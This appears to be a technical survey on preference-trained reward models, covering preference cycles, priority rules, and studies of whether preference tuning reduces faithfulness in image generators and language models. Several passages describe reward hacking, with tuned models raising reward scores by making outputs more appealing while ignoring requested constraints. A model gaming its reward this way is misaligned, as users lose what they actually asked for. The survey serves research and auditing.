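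They acknowledge that ordered scores suit only goals that nobody would trade off, that such goals may be uncommon, and that optimising ordered scores is still hard. Ordered scores are also a problem for chatbots, because no chatbot follows an instruction every time and two models hardly ever have exactly the same failure rate. Under a strict comparison, a dull model that fails 1.00% of the time would rank above a delightful one that fails 1.01% of the time, so appeal would almost never count. A cap, such as "at most 1% of outputs may break the limit", is probably closer to what most teams want, though its mathematics is less tidy.

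### Cycles have no score at all

So far we have assumed that the labellers' rule ranks outputs consistently. A priority rule that ignores small differences doesn't, as the three notes to parents showed. For example, suppose output X meets 6 constraints and has an appeal of 1, Y meets 5 and has an appeal of 2, and Z meets 4 and has an appeal of 3. If labellers ignore any gap of less than two constraints, they prefer Y to X and Z to Y on appeal, but X to Z on constraints. No single score can place Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z.

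Real votes are never unanimous, so suppose that each winner gets 70%. The log-odds of each win are then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these numbers is a difference between two scores, and differences around a closed loop always cancel to zero:

$$(r_Y - r_X) + (r_Z - r_Y) + (r_X - r_Z) = 0$$

The votes give about 2.5 instead. If every pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores for X, Y and Z are all equal, so the reward model predicts a 50–50 split for each pair despite the three clear majorities. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change these predictions.

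The error is even larger if one pair is missing. Suppose labellers only compare similar outputs, so they vote on X with Y and Y with Z, but never X with Z. The scores then fit both sets of votes perfectly but predict that Z beats X 84% of the time, when Z would get 30% in a real vote. The scores combine two preferences that each forgave a small lapse into a strong preference for Z, the output that meets the fewest constraints. Teams that want labellers to overlook near misses should therefore also collect votes on pairs of very different outputs.

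Preferences can form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks the outputs X, Z, Y from best to worst, a second ranks them Y, X, Z, and a third ranks them Z, Y, X. Two of the three prefer Y to X, two prefer Z to Y, and two prefer X to Z. Dong and colleagues use an example with the same two-thirds majorities, where the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1. They also show that more detailed features can make this problem worse. With coarse features, a reward model loses information because it can't tell some outputs apart. Finer features recover that information but also expose cycles that coarse ones hide. In their experiments with ratings of jokes and sushi and with chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with a feature list of medium length.

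### Xing's test, and a ranking that goes wrong

Xing generalizes the loop to a test for any set of vote shares. A Bradley–Terry score can represent the shares if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared outputs. The sum can be nonzero even when the majority is right in every comparison.

In Xing's example, answer A is truly better than B, and B is better than C, by equal steps. Labellers find some pairs much easier to judge than others. Perhaps B and C share a layout, so C's faults stand out line by line, while A is organised differently and takes work to compare with either. With one choice of numbers that Xing considers, 100 votes on each pair would divide roughly like this:

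| Pair | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 88 | 12 |

A wins both of its comparisons, so counting majorities would rank the answers correctly. But when every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total votes. A has 120 and B has 128, so the reward model puts B first. B gained its lead from an easy comparison with a weak answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise warns that a single score can misrank answers even when the preferences contain no cycle.

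Labels can pass the test and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose every labeller adds the same bonus for lively prose, whatever the other answer is. Because the bonus depends only on the answer that receives it, it cancels around every loop and a single score can represent it perfectly. The reward model will still give the wrong water-bottle description the higher score whenever the bonus is larger than the penalty for breaking the word limit.

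Xing applied the test to 57,477 public votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each chatbot as one item. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance accounts for some of that, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which each chatbot had a true score. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them. The result held with other minimum numbers of votes, and the estimated excess over chance was largest for coding prompts, where answers may be harder to judge.

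The cycles are real but small. The best single score loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after adjusting for chance. In the invented cycle with 70% majorities, the loss is about 0.12 bits, roughly 90 times the adjusted figure. Xing cautions that the votes mix many prompts and voters, which could produce cycles even if no voter's attention lapsed, and that Arena chose which chatbots to compare. A reward model has to score answers to a single prompt, and averaging over prompts could also hide cycles among those answers.

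AI judges can produce cycles too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports three-way cycles in 4.7% of the cases tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Some of these may be due to random error, since one mistaken verdict out of three is enough to create a cycle.

### A good fit can hide the wrong rule

Research on consumer choice suggests that, even if cycles are rare, a reward model may predict held-out votes well without having learned the labellers' rule. In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) studied how people choose apartments from lists of different lengths. They expected a compensatory model to predict less accurately as people changed how they processed the options. The model's weights shifted as expected, but its accuracy didn't drop, so accuracy alone would not have revealed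 a problem.

Johnson, Meyer and Ghose found in *When Choice Models Fail* (1989) that compensatory models can approximate other decision rules badly when attributes are negatively correlated, meaning that options strong in one respect tend to be weak in another.

A small example shows why. Suppose a prompt has ten constraints, and labellers reject any output that meets fewer than six, then choose by appeal. Here are two sets of five outputs, again described by constraints met and appeal:

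- Positively correlated: (2, 2), (4, 4), (6, 6), (8, 8), (10, 10)
- Negatively correlated: (2, 8), (4, 6), (6, 4), (8, 2), (10, 0)

Each set contains nine pairs with at least one acceptable output. In the first set, a weighted sum with any positive weights ranks all nine pairs correctly, because the output that meets more constraints is also more appealing. In the second, a sum that gives constraints more weight ranks six correctly, and one that gives appeal more weight ranks only three correctly. The sum that favors appeal also ranks (2, 8) first, although that output meets just two constraints. Votes on the first set can't show which positive weights are better, since all of them fit perfectly. A neural network could represent the cut-off exactly, but the first set contains no evidence of a cut-off.

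Tuning may move a model from conditions like the first set towards conditions like the second. Early in training, outputs differ mainly in general quality, and a muddled answer is often both dull and incomplete. Selection by reward removes the outputs that are bad in both respects. Suppose half of all answers follow the instructions and, independently, half are appealing. If a filter discards the answers that are neither, only half of the remaining compliant answers are appealing but all of the non-compliant ones are, so the filter alone has created a negative correlation. And once a model writes about as well as it can within a word limit, it can only be more vivid by exceeding the limit. This is an argument from selection, not a measured result, but it gives a reason to expect that, after tuning, a reward model will fail on a conflict that its training data rarely contained.

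Labellers may also change their behaviour. *Correlation, Conflict, and Choice* (1993) predicts that people make more trade-offs as attributes become more negatively correlated. If labellers do this, a weighted sum will fit their votes better, but the votes will no longer follow the requirement in the guideline.

An auditor should measure a reward model's accuracy separately on conflict pairs, where one output follows the instruction and the other is more appealing. If 80% of test pairs contain no conflict and the model gets them all right, its overall accuracy will be 90% even if it is at chance on the rest. The auditor should repeat the check with outputs from the tuned model, since the reward model will have to score those.

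### What replaces a single score, and at what cost

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores several attributes separately still can't represent a preference cycle, just as a single score can't, if its final decision rests on a linear total of those scores.

Hüyük and colleagues instead learn an ordered set of reward functions from choices. Their method, called LORI, also learns how big a difference must be before it counts. With two reward functions, the chance of preferring one option is:

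$$P(\text{prefer B}) = P(\text{B clearly better on 1}) + P(\text{no clear difference on 1}) \times P(\text{B clearly better on 2})$$

This is a noisy version of the rule that produced the cycle among X, Y and Z, so LORI can fit such a cycle, and it doesn't need a list of attributes in advance.

They tested LORI on 2.45 million preferences implied by American decisions about who should receive a donated liver. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days a transplant would add). With a single reward, one day of need was always worth about 1.6 days of benefit. With LORI, no benefit could compensate for a gap in need of more than about 65 days. This matches the American system, which first offers each organ according to how ill patients are. An auditor could check whether labels show the same pattern, with extra appeal no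 longer helping beyond a certain number of broken constraints.

On simulated choices between cancer treatments, LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. The test favoured LORI because the simulation used its own model of choice, with two ordered goals. Training treatment plans on LORI's rewards also required an algorithm designed for ordered goals, and the advantage of these plans over those from a single reward varied widely across five runs. A priority rule is a strong assumption, and it would not fit labellers who make trade-offs well.

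A general preference model requires fewer assumptions than a single reward score. It compares two outputs and predicts which one people will choose, so it can learn that Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use such a model to train a chatbot in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. With no score to maximise, they look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a chatbot that no other chatbot would beat more than half the time. If 70% of people prefer the winner in each pairing of X, Y and Z, the equilibrium is to produce each output a third of the time.

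Munos and colleagues argue that this treats a divided population more fairly. In their example, three groups of people disagree in a cycle, and a tiny change in the size of one group makes a reward-trained model switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium hardly changes. A preference model also depends less on which outputs are in the training data than a reward does, because a reward scores each output relative to the others in that data. But an equal mix of X, Y and Z doesn't help a user who needed all six constraints met.

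This approach also has the problem with averages. Suppose that labellers follow a strict priority rule, and compare the lively model that complies 90% of the time with the careful one that always complies. The lively model wins whenever it complies, so it wins 90% of comparisons. On this measure it would stay ahead until its compliance fell to 50%, which is worse for the requirement than the 64% threshold under the single score.

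Pairwise models also need more computation. Scoring 100 candidate answers takes 100 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 4,950, and the result can depend on which answer comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids most of this computation by giving each answer a short list of numbers and calculating every comparison from those lists. Two numbers per answer are enough for the cycle above. If X, Y and Z are equally spaced around a circle of the right size, the method reproduces all three 70% majorities. On a test made of cyclic preferences, the method was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. The method also did better than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

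### Tracing a failure to its source

Having only one number is the cause of fewer failures than it might seem. These patterns help an auditor decide what to change:

| What the auditor finds | Where the failure comes from | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Most labellers choose the livelier output even when it breaks a requirement | The labels | The question, the guideline or the checks on screen |
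| Labellers choose the compliant output, but the reward model doesn't | An additive formula, features that miss the breach, or too few conflict pairs | Add a pass-or-fail input and more conflict pairs |
| The reward model ranks single outputs correctly, but the tuned model still trades some failures for appeal | One number, averaged over outputs | A larger weight, a cap on the failure rate or ordered rewards |
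| Log-odds around loops are further from zero than chance can explain | Votes that no single number can represent | Find out whether labellers ignore small gaps or disagree with one another, then consider a pairwise model |

The water-bottle labels belong in the first row. Most labellers chose the 140-word description, so a pairwise model or an ordered pair of rewards fitted to the same choices would also rank it higher. Xing likewise points out that general preference models can reproduce the votes, including cycles, without revealing what labellers would have chosen if they had noticed everything that mattered.

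## Testing whether tuning costs image generators faithfulness to the prompt

To find out what tuning changed, an auditor has to compare an image generator's pictures from before and after it. Most prompts are poor tests of faithfulness because a picture can become more appealing and still follow them. A picture of three red apples, for example, can have warm light, sharp detail and the right number of apples. Prompts that ask for a look most people dislike, such as murky colours or an angry face, are better tests because the model can't satisfy both the request and common taste.

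A test based on this idea needs a base model, a tuned version of it, and two measurements of every picture: whether it shows what the prompt asked for, and how attractive it looks to a judge who hasn't read the prompt. A judge who has read the prompt may also give the picture credit for following it.

### Prompts that ask for a bad-looking picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, using 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly chose two to four visual qualities from a list that included clarity, colour, lighting and emotion. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, then worked into the prompt the wording that a labelling guideline uses for a "bad" rating on each quality. A caption about a cyclist might become a request for a cyclist in dull colours and flat light, hard to make out against a cluttered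 street. People want such pictures for satire, experimental art and some technical purposes.

Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the altered prompt. These pairs can test reward models too. Given the altered prompt, a reward model that takes account of it should give the higher score to the picture that fits it better:

| Model | What it learned from | Higher score for the better-fitting picture |
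|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Matching pictures with text | 96.5% |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with text | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Human preferences | 85.1% |
| HPS | Human preferences | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Human preferences | 76.2% |
| MPS | Human preferences | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Human preferences | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Human preferences | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP are small, older models, so the prompts can't have been too hard to understand. ImageReward started from BLIP, and PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 started from CLIP, so preference training probably explains most of their losses, which range from 6 points for PickScore to 35 for HPSv2.1. HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually giving the higher score to the picture that didn't match the prompt.

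Qwen3-VL, rather than people, supplied the reference verdicts on which picture fitted the prompt better, and it had also written the prompts. Guo and colleagues defend this by arguing that the question is one of fact, not taste. As a check, 18 people labelled 40 images, and Qwen3-VL agreed with them 92% of the time, excluding ties. But the researchers left out images that might upset people, so the check covers the emotional prompts least well. GPT-5-Chat agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85% of pairs, with GPT-5-Chat's ties counted as votes for the ordinary picture. PickScore's 85% is therefore about as good as the agreement between two capable judges, so small differences near the top of the table mean little, but HPSv3's 38% is far below that level.

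A reward model that gave murky pictures higher scores whatever the prompt would also do well on this test. An auditor who repeats the test should score each pair against the plain caption as well, for which the other picture is the right choice.

A narrower experiment changed only the emotion. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana, Google's image model, to make a picture expressing happiness, then edited it to express anger, fear or sadness and tried to keep everything else the same. Each model scored both versions against a prompt that described the negative emotion. These are the shares of pairs in which the matching picture got the higher score:

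| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

Only the negative versions had been edited, so small editing flaws may have lowered their scores. But BLIP's results show that the emotions were visible, and flaws alone are unlikely to explain why HPSv3 scored the happy picture higher than the angry one four times in five.

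Reward models show the same preferences when they score real art. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73 with a prompt that named its style, while Nano Banana's ordinary pictures averaged 12.1. Some reward models scored a set of about 10,000 real artworks below pictures from early image generators. Most of these reward models were trained on generated pictures, so they may score paintings low only because paintings differ from their training data. Guo and colleagues reply that the reason makes no difference when a generator is being trained, because it loses reward for such styles either way.

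### The same prompts before and after tuning

Guo and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models, because bias in a reward model doesn't prove that the generators tuned on it got worse. Each model made one picture from the plain caption and another from the altered prompt. They counted a success when Qwen3-VL judged that the second picture fitted the altered prompt better than the first. The table also gives BLIP's score for the match with the altered prompt, and HPSv3's score against the plain caption as a measure of conventional appeal.

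| Base model and what the tuning rewarded | Success | BLIP match | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev, tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP (DanceFlux) | 56.0% → 36.3% | 0.893 → 0.813 | 9.1 → 12.8 |
| SDXL, tuned for aesthetics (Playground) | 71.7% → 58.0% | 0.915 → 0.912 | 4.4 → 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned on PickScore | 70.7% → 68.7% | 0.938 → 0.942 | 6.5 → 10.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned on correct objects, counts and colours | 70.7% → 72.3% | 0.938 → 0.958 | 6.5 → 6.6 |
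| Flux Dev, tuned on following complex prompts (PrefFlux) | 56.0% → 59.7% | 0.893 → 0.917 | 9.1 → 10.2 |

DanceFlux succeeded on about 109 of the 300 prompts, compared with 168 for its base model. Playground succeeded on 174, compared with 215 for its base model. Chance would produce drops this large less than once in 100,000 tries. DanceFlux did worse than its base model even though its reward included CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches the prompt.

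The PickScore-tuned model succeeded on about six fewer prompts than its base, a difference well within chance (p = 0.57). A sample of 300 could miss a drop of a few points, but not one as large as DanceFlux's. Yet the PickScore-tuned model's pictures became much more attractive on prompts that asked for the opposite. Both results are possible because the success measure compares two pictures from the same model, and even a small difference in the right direction counts as success. If tuning brightens both pictures, the one from the altered prompt can still be the duller of the two but much less dull than the user wanted. Having a judge compare the base model's picture with the tuned model's and choose which fits the prompt better would settle whether tuning reduces faithfulness.

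Playground's match with the altered prompt, however, hardly changed when scored with BLIP. BLIP's scores may mostly reflect whether the main subject is present, which is what Guo and colleagues used them to check. Still, of the three appeal-tuned models, only DanceFlux did clearly worse on both measures.

DanceFlux was also worse than Flux Dev at showing negative emotions. On BLIP's measure of how well pictures showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for each. DanceFlux did better on happiness, scoring 0.61 to Flux Dev's 0.50. In another test, the researchers gave DanceFlux a picture that already had the requested bad look, and the prompt that asked for it. DanceFlux's version scored 3.1 points higher on HPSv3 than the original.

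Flux Krea is an exception. Its makers also tuned it on preferences, yet it succeeded on 78.3% of the prompts, the best result of any Flux model. They tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general average, and one of their aims was to avoid the typical look of AI pictures. They also started from a rawer version of Flux than Flux Dev, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison, and Guo and colleagues can't tell whether the lighter tuning or the unusual taste explains the result. Nano Banana succeeded on 99% of the prompts, so a polished commercial model can evidently make ugly pictures on request, although outsiders don't know how much preference tuning Nano Banana had.

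### Attractive faces

Faces are well suited to closer study because people judge their appeal quickly and agree about it fairly well. Mannering and colleagues first examined the labels by having 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive they found each face.

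The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should differ little in image quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), but the tendency was weaker under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028). The order of the tasks is a weakness, because ranking a face highly may have made it seem more attractive.

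The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard comparing attractive generated faces with less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning two comparisons in three. The researchers chose the pairs to illustrate the effect, so the result shows only that this could happen on a real leaderboard. The study shows that appeal affected judgments of quality, but participants had no prompt to compare the faces with, so they never had to choose between appeal and faithfulness.

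The reward models had learned a similar preference. Mannering and colleagues took 100 faces and edited 40 attributes one at a time, such as hair colour and the shape of the nose, and scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face". For four of the five preference models, "attractive" was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score:

| Reward model | Correlation between score and "attractive" edits |
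|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest attributes for CLIP or for an older aesthetics predictor, neither of which learned from human preference comparisons. An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change the picture in other ways, but HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness, at 0.35, on two sets of real photographs. More detailed captions from a language model usually weakened the correlation without removing it.

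The most striking result concerns the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The generators tested start from random noise, and a method called ReNO adjusts that noise over several steps to raise a reward, without changing the generator. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, 20 steps raised the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of SDXL-Turbo's from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward a match with the prompt, yet its scores rose as the faces stopped matching it. The attractiveness figures come from a classifier that agreed with human labels 81% of the time on faces it hadn't seen, which is accurate enough for a change as large as PixArt-α's.

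This is evidence about the reward rather than about tuning, because ReNO optimises one picture at a time. Mannering and colleagues did tune two generators, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both became more attractive, younger and more often female. But these runs didn't use prompts for unattractive faces, so they show that tuning changed the kind of face the models produce by default, not that it overrode a request.

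Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. In their formula, S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose the two β values so that the new score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the old one. They calibrated each correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction, and none exceeded 0.11 afterwards.

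The correction suits prompts that don't mention looks. If a prompt asks for an unattractive face, a neutral score isn't enough, because the reward should favour the less attractive picture. The researchers also didn't tune a generator on the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether the correction would stop the drift in faces.

### The cost on ordinary prompts

Few people ask for ugly pictures, so the effect on everyday requests matters more to most users. *POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest comparisons. It trains a language model to rewrite users' prompts before they reach the image generator, which it leaves unchanged. An AI judge compares the resulting pictures on image quality, two measures of faithfulness to the prompt and, in one version, aesthetics.

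GPT-4o compared the rewriter's results with pictures from DALL-E 3 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. Without the aesthetics reward, the rewriter won 47.6% of comparisons on aesthetics and 56.1% on faithfulness. Adding the reward raised its win rate on aesthetics to 81.8% and cut its win rate on faithfulness to 42.4%. The rewriter had learned to add objects and ornament, which drew attention away from the main subject. Part of the reason may be that faithfulness had two of the judge's three votes without the aesthetics reward but only two of four with it.

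The 14-point fall looks different beside the results for the users' own prompts. The table shows how often each generator beat DALL-E 3 on faithfulness:

| Generator | User's own prompt | Rewritten, no aesthetics reward | Rewritten, with aesthetics reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 41.9% | 56.1% | 42.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 36.0% | 57.5% | 39.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 42.5% | 54.2% | 40.1% |
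| JanusPro | 39.2% | 42.1% | 31.7% |

The aesthetics reward eliminated most of the potential gain in prompt faithfulness for the two FLUX models, though they remained at least as faithful as their base models. JanusPro became less faithful than its base model. A team that compares its tuned model only with the base model would miss the forgone gain in the first two rows.

Research on reward hacking, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, provides a second source of evidence. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned Janus-Pro generators on different rewards and tracked several measures during training. With HPS as the reward, measures of appeal rose while scores on automatic checks of the objects and their arrangement fell. The pictures became vivid and over-saturated. When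 the reward was an object detector or a model that scores how well the picture matches the prompt, the pattern reversed, and pictures became plainer as their objects became more accurate. Every reward also produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. In 202 pairs where only one picture had such flaws, HPS scored the picture without them higher only 53% of the time.

Results on separate benchmarks are more mixed. On WISE, whose prompts require some background knowledge, GPT-4o scores how consistent each picture is with its prompt. HPS training raised this score from 0.242 to 0.296 for the smaller Janus-Pro model and lowered it from 0.434 to 0.416 for the larger one. The smaller model may have been weak enough that almost any training helped. On another benchmark, the smaller model's match with its prompts stayed at 0.51 after HPS training but reached 0.54 with the object detector as the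 reward. As with the FLUX models, the main drawback of HPS training was that it didn't improve faithfulness.

AI judges supply most of the measurements in studies like these, but for *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 12 experts compare pictures separately on aesthetics, faithfulness and image quality. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore made its pictures more attractive but lowered their quality (sharpness, sound structure and freedom from distortion). The researchers don't report that this tuning reduced faithfulness. Tuning the same model to render legible text raised its lettering accuracy from 58% to 91% but made its pictures less attractive. So tuning for either appeal or one narrow kind of instruction following can worsen the other.

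### Do reward models undervalue rich pictures?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP stick too closely to the prompt and mark down pictures with rich detail. Their argument treats CLIP's score as a ratio:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\text{information shared by picture and prompt}}{\sqrt{\text{information in prompt} \times \text{information in picture}}}$$

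Suppose the prompt is "a cat". A picture of a cat in a richly furnished room contains a lot of information that the prompt doesn't mention. This information increases the denominator but barely changes the numerator, so the score falls, although many people would prefer this picture to one of a cat on a blank background.

To test whether tuning makes image generators less faithful to the prompt, Ba and colleagues had a language model enrich users' prompts. Images made from the enriched prompts scored lower on CLIP (0.326 compared with 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 compared with 0.955), but HPS and PickScore hardly changed. A separate aesthetics score rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

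Their larger dataset adds a picture from an enriched prompt to each of 360,000 labelled pairs and ranks it above both originals, though nobody compared them. PickScore already scored the enriched picture above the one a person had chosen in 75% of cases, which doesn't look like a strong bias against detail. A new reward model that doesn't take the prompt as input did so in 100% of cases, so it had certainly learned to recognise the enriched pictures. Whether they were better depends on the user. Someone who types "a cat" may welcome added furniture, but not if they need the picture for a flashcard. In POET's case, such additions made pictures less faithful to the prompt.

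Human judgments give their view some support. Ten annotators preferred pictures from a generator tuned on the prompt-blind reward over the base model's in 71% of comparisons. They considered both visual appeal and how well the picture expressed the prompt, so their choices are also overall preference labels and can't show which of the two decided them.

These findings don't contradict those of Guo and colleagues. A single reward model can give lower scores both to detail that the prompt doesn't mention and to dull colours that the prompt explicitly requests. In both cases, the model doesn't use the prompt to infer which look the user wants.

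### Raters often do choose the more faithful picture

Ba and colleagues' results also suggest that image labels reward faithfulness to the prompt. On the original Pick-a-Pic pairs, which people labeled, CLIP's score for how well an image matches the prompt predicted the winner 64% of the time. The aesthetics predictor was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. It should have done better if these users had mostly clicked on the prettier picture.

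It may just be a poor measure of these users' taste. The prompt-blind reward model, trained on such choices, predicted 65% of them from the pictures alone, slightly more than CLIP did with the prompt. PickScore, which uses both the pictures and the prompt, reached 75%. The votes seem to reflect both the match with the prompt and qualities visible without it.

Faithfulness probably counts for more in Pick-a-Pic's votes because the voters judged images made from their own prompts, and because much of the dataset comes from older generators, which often got the prompt wrong in obvious ways. As generators improve, both images in a pair will more often be about equally faithful, so appeal will decide more of the votes even if people's priorities stay the same.

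In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) pair each picture with its real caption and with one altered by a language model, for example by changing "inside" to "outside", and train the generator to favour the real one. Because both captions go with the same picture, the picture's appeal can't affect the comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched prompts better and scored higher with preference models when tuned this way than when tuned the usual way on pairs of pictures. Training for faithfulness can therefore improve appeal as well.

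### From conflict prompts to everyday ones

Tuning has small effects on standard benchmarks of ordinary prompts. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on several rewards and tested it on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions. The base model scored 0.69, compared with 0.70 after tuning on ImageReward, 0.69 on HPSv2 and 0.66 on PickScore. The drop with PickScore came mostly from colour. The share of pictures with the right colours fell from 80% to 74%, and the share with the right colour on the right object fell from 55% to 48%. When CLIP's matching score was the only reward, training collapsed and the GenEval score dropped to 0.13, so a measure that works well for checking faithfulness can still be a poor reward.

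A small drop in average success can hide a large drop for some users. Suppose one prompt in 20 asks for an unpopular look, and tuning lowers success on those prompts by 20 points, as it did for DanceFlux, but doesn't affect the others. Overall success then falls by one point, which most benchmarks couldn't distinguish from noise. People who make horror illustrations or anti-war posters would notice the drop far more. In one anti-war example from Guo and colleagues, DanceFlux made a clean picture with a warm, even happy feeling, and HPSv3 scored it highest of the five images it rated.

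Results from conflict prompts provide little evidence about counting. An extra apple doesn't make a picture prettier, so nothing in these experiments suggests that a generator tuned towards bright colours would add one. A generator might still add apples if its reward favours fuller scenes, as POET's did, but an auditor would have to test that separately.

Many everyday prompts fall between the two extremes. A property photographer may want a room under flat grey light, a hospital may want a nurse who looks tired, and an online shop may need its water bottle on a plain white background with nothing else in view. Each of these requests calls for less brightness, cheer or detail than the reward models tend to favour. None of these studies measures how much tuning reduces faithfulness on such prompts. A team could measure this by picking a few hundred of its own users' prompts that specify a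 plain, dark, old or unhappy look, running them through the base and tuned models with the same starting noise, and asking people which picture shows what the prompt requested. It should report the result separately from the score on prompts about objects and numbers, because failures there may have different causes and remedies.

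## Testing whether tuning costs language models instruction following

For text responses, a short program can check many instructions exactly, and lively prose can't affect the result. The best-known such test is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints, such as a length limit, a required keyword or a format. An auditor runs IFEval on a model before and after preference tuning and compares the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

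IFEval has become too easy for the best models. *PrefPO* (2026) reports scores of 81.3% for GPT-4o, 87.2% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for GPT-5. The test also uses only 25 kinds of constraint, so a higher score may just mean that a model was trained on those 25. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which adds 58 new kinds of constraint to requests from real chatbot users. At publication, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

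Both tests have a strict score and a loose one. Under the loose score, an answer also passes if it complies after the program removes its first or last line, so an opening such as "Here is your description:" doesn't make it fail.

### Why the test needs two scores

A pass rate doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the auditor also needs a quality score. A common method is to give an AI judge the answer and the request without its constraints, and ask it to rate the answer from 1 to 10.

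Suppose the judge gives any vivid description of the bottle a 9, the plain one a 6, and the three words "Steel water bottle." a 2. The table compares three versions of a chatbot, with invented shares of each kind of answer:

| Version | What it writes | Pass rate | Average quality | Compliant and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% plain, 30% vivid but too long, 10% vivid within the limits | 70% | 7.2 | 70% |
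| Tuned on overall preferences | 10% plain, 70% vivid but too long, 20% vivid within the limits | 30% | 8.7 | 30% |
| Trained on constraint checks | 20% plain, 10% vivid within the limits, 70% three words | 100% | 3.5 | 30% |

Choosing by quality alone would favour the second version and choosing by pass rate alone would favour the third, but the shop owner would be worse off with either. The last column matters most, and it can't always be calculated from the two averages. If half of a model's answers comply and half are useful, the share that are both could be anything from zero to 50%.

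An average pass rate can also hide a loss when tuning helps a model meet some constraints but not others. One prompt that Pyatkin and colleagues reproduce asks for at least 972 words and at least six highlighted sections. Tuning that makes answers longer and more formatted would help a model meet those constraints, but would make it more likely to break a limit such as "at most 100 words". If the pass rate rose by ten points on minimum lengths and fell by ten points on maximum lengths, the average might not change. Auditors should therefore report results separately for constraints that make answers less appealing, for the same reason that prompts for murky pictures made a better test of image generators.

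### Before-and-after results are few and mixed

The clearest loss of instruction following comes from Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already learned to imitate good answers. The rough measures of appeal here are Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with another model's.

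| Version | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| Standard update | 21.8 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
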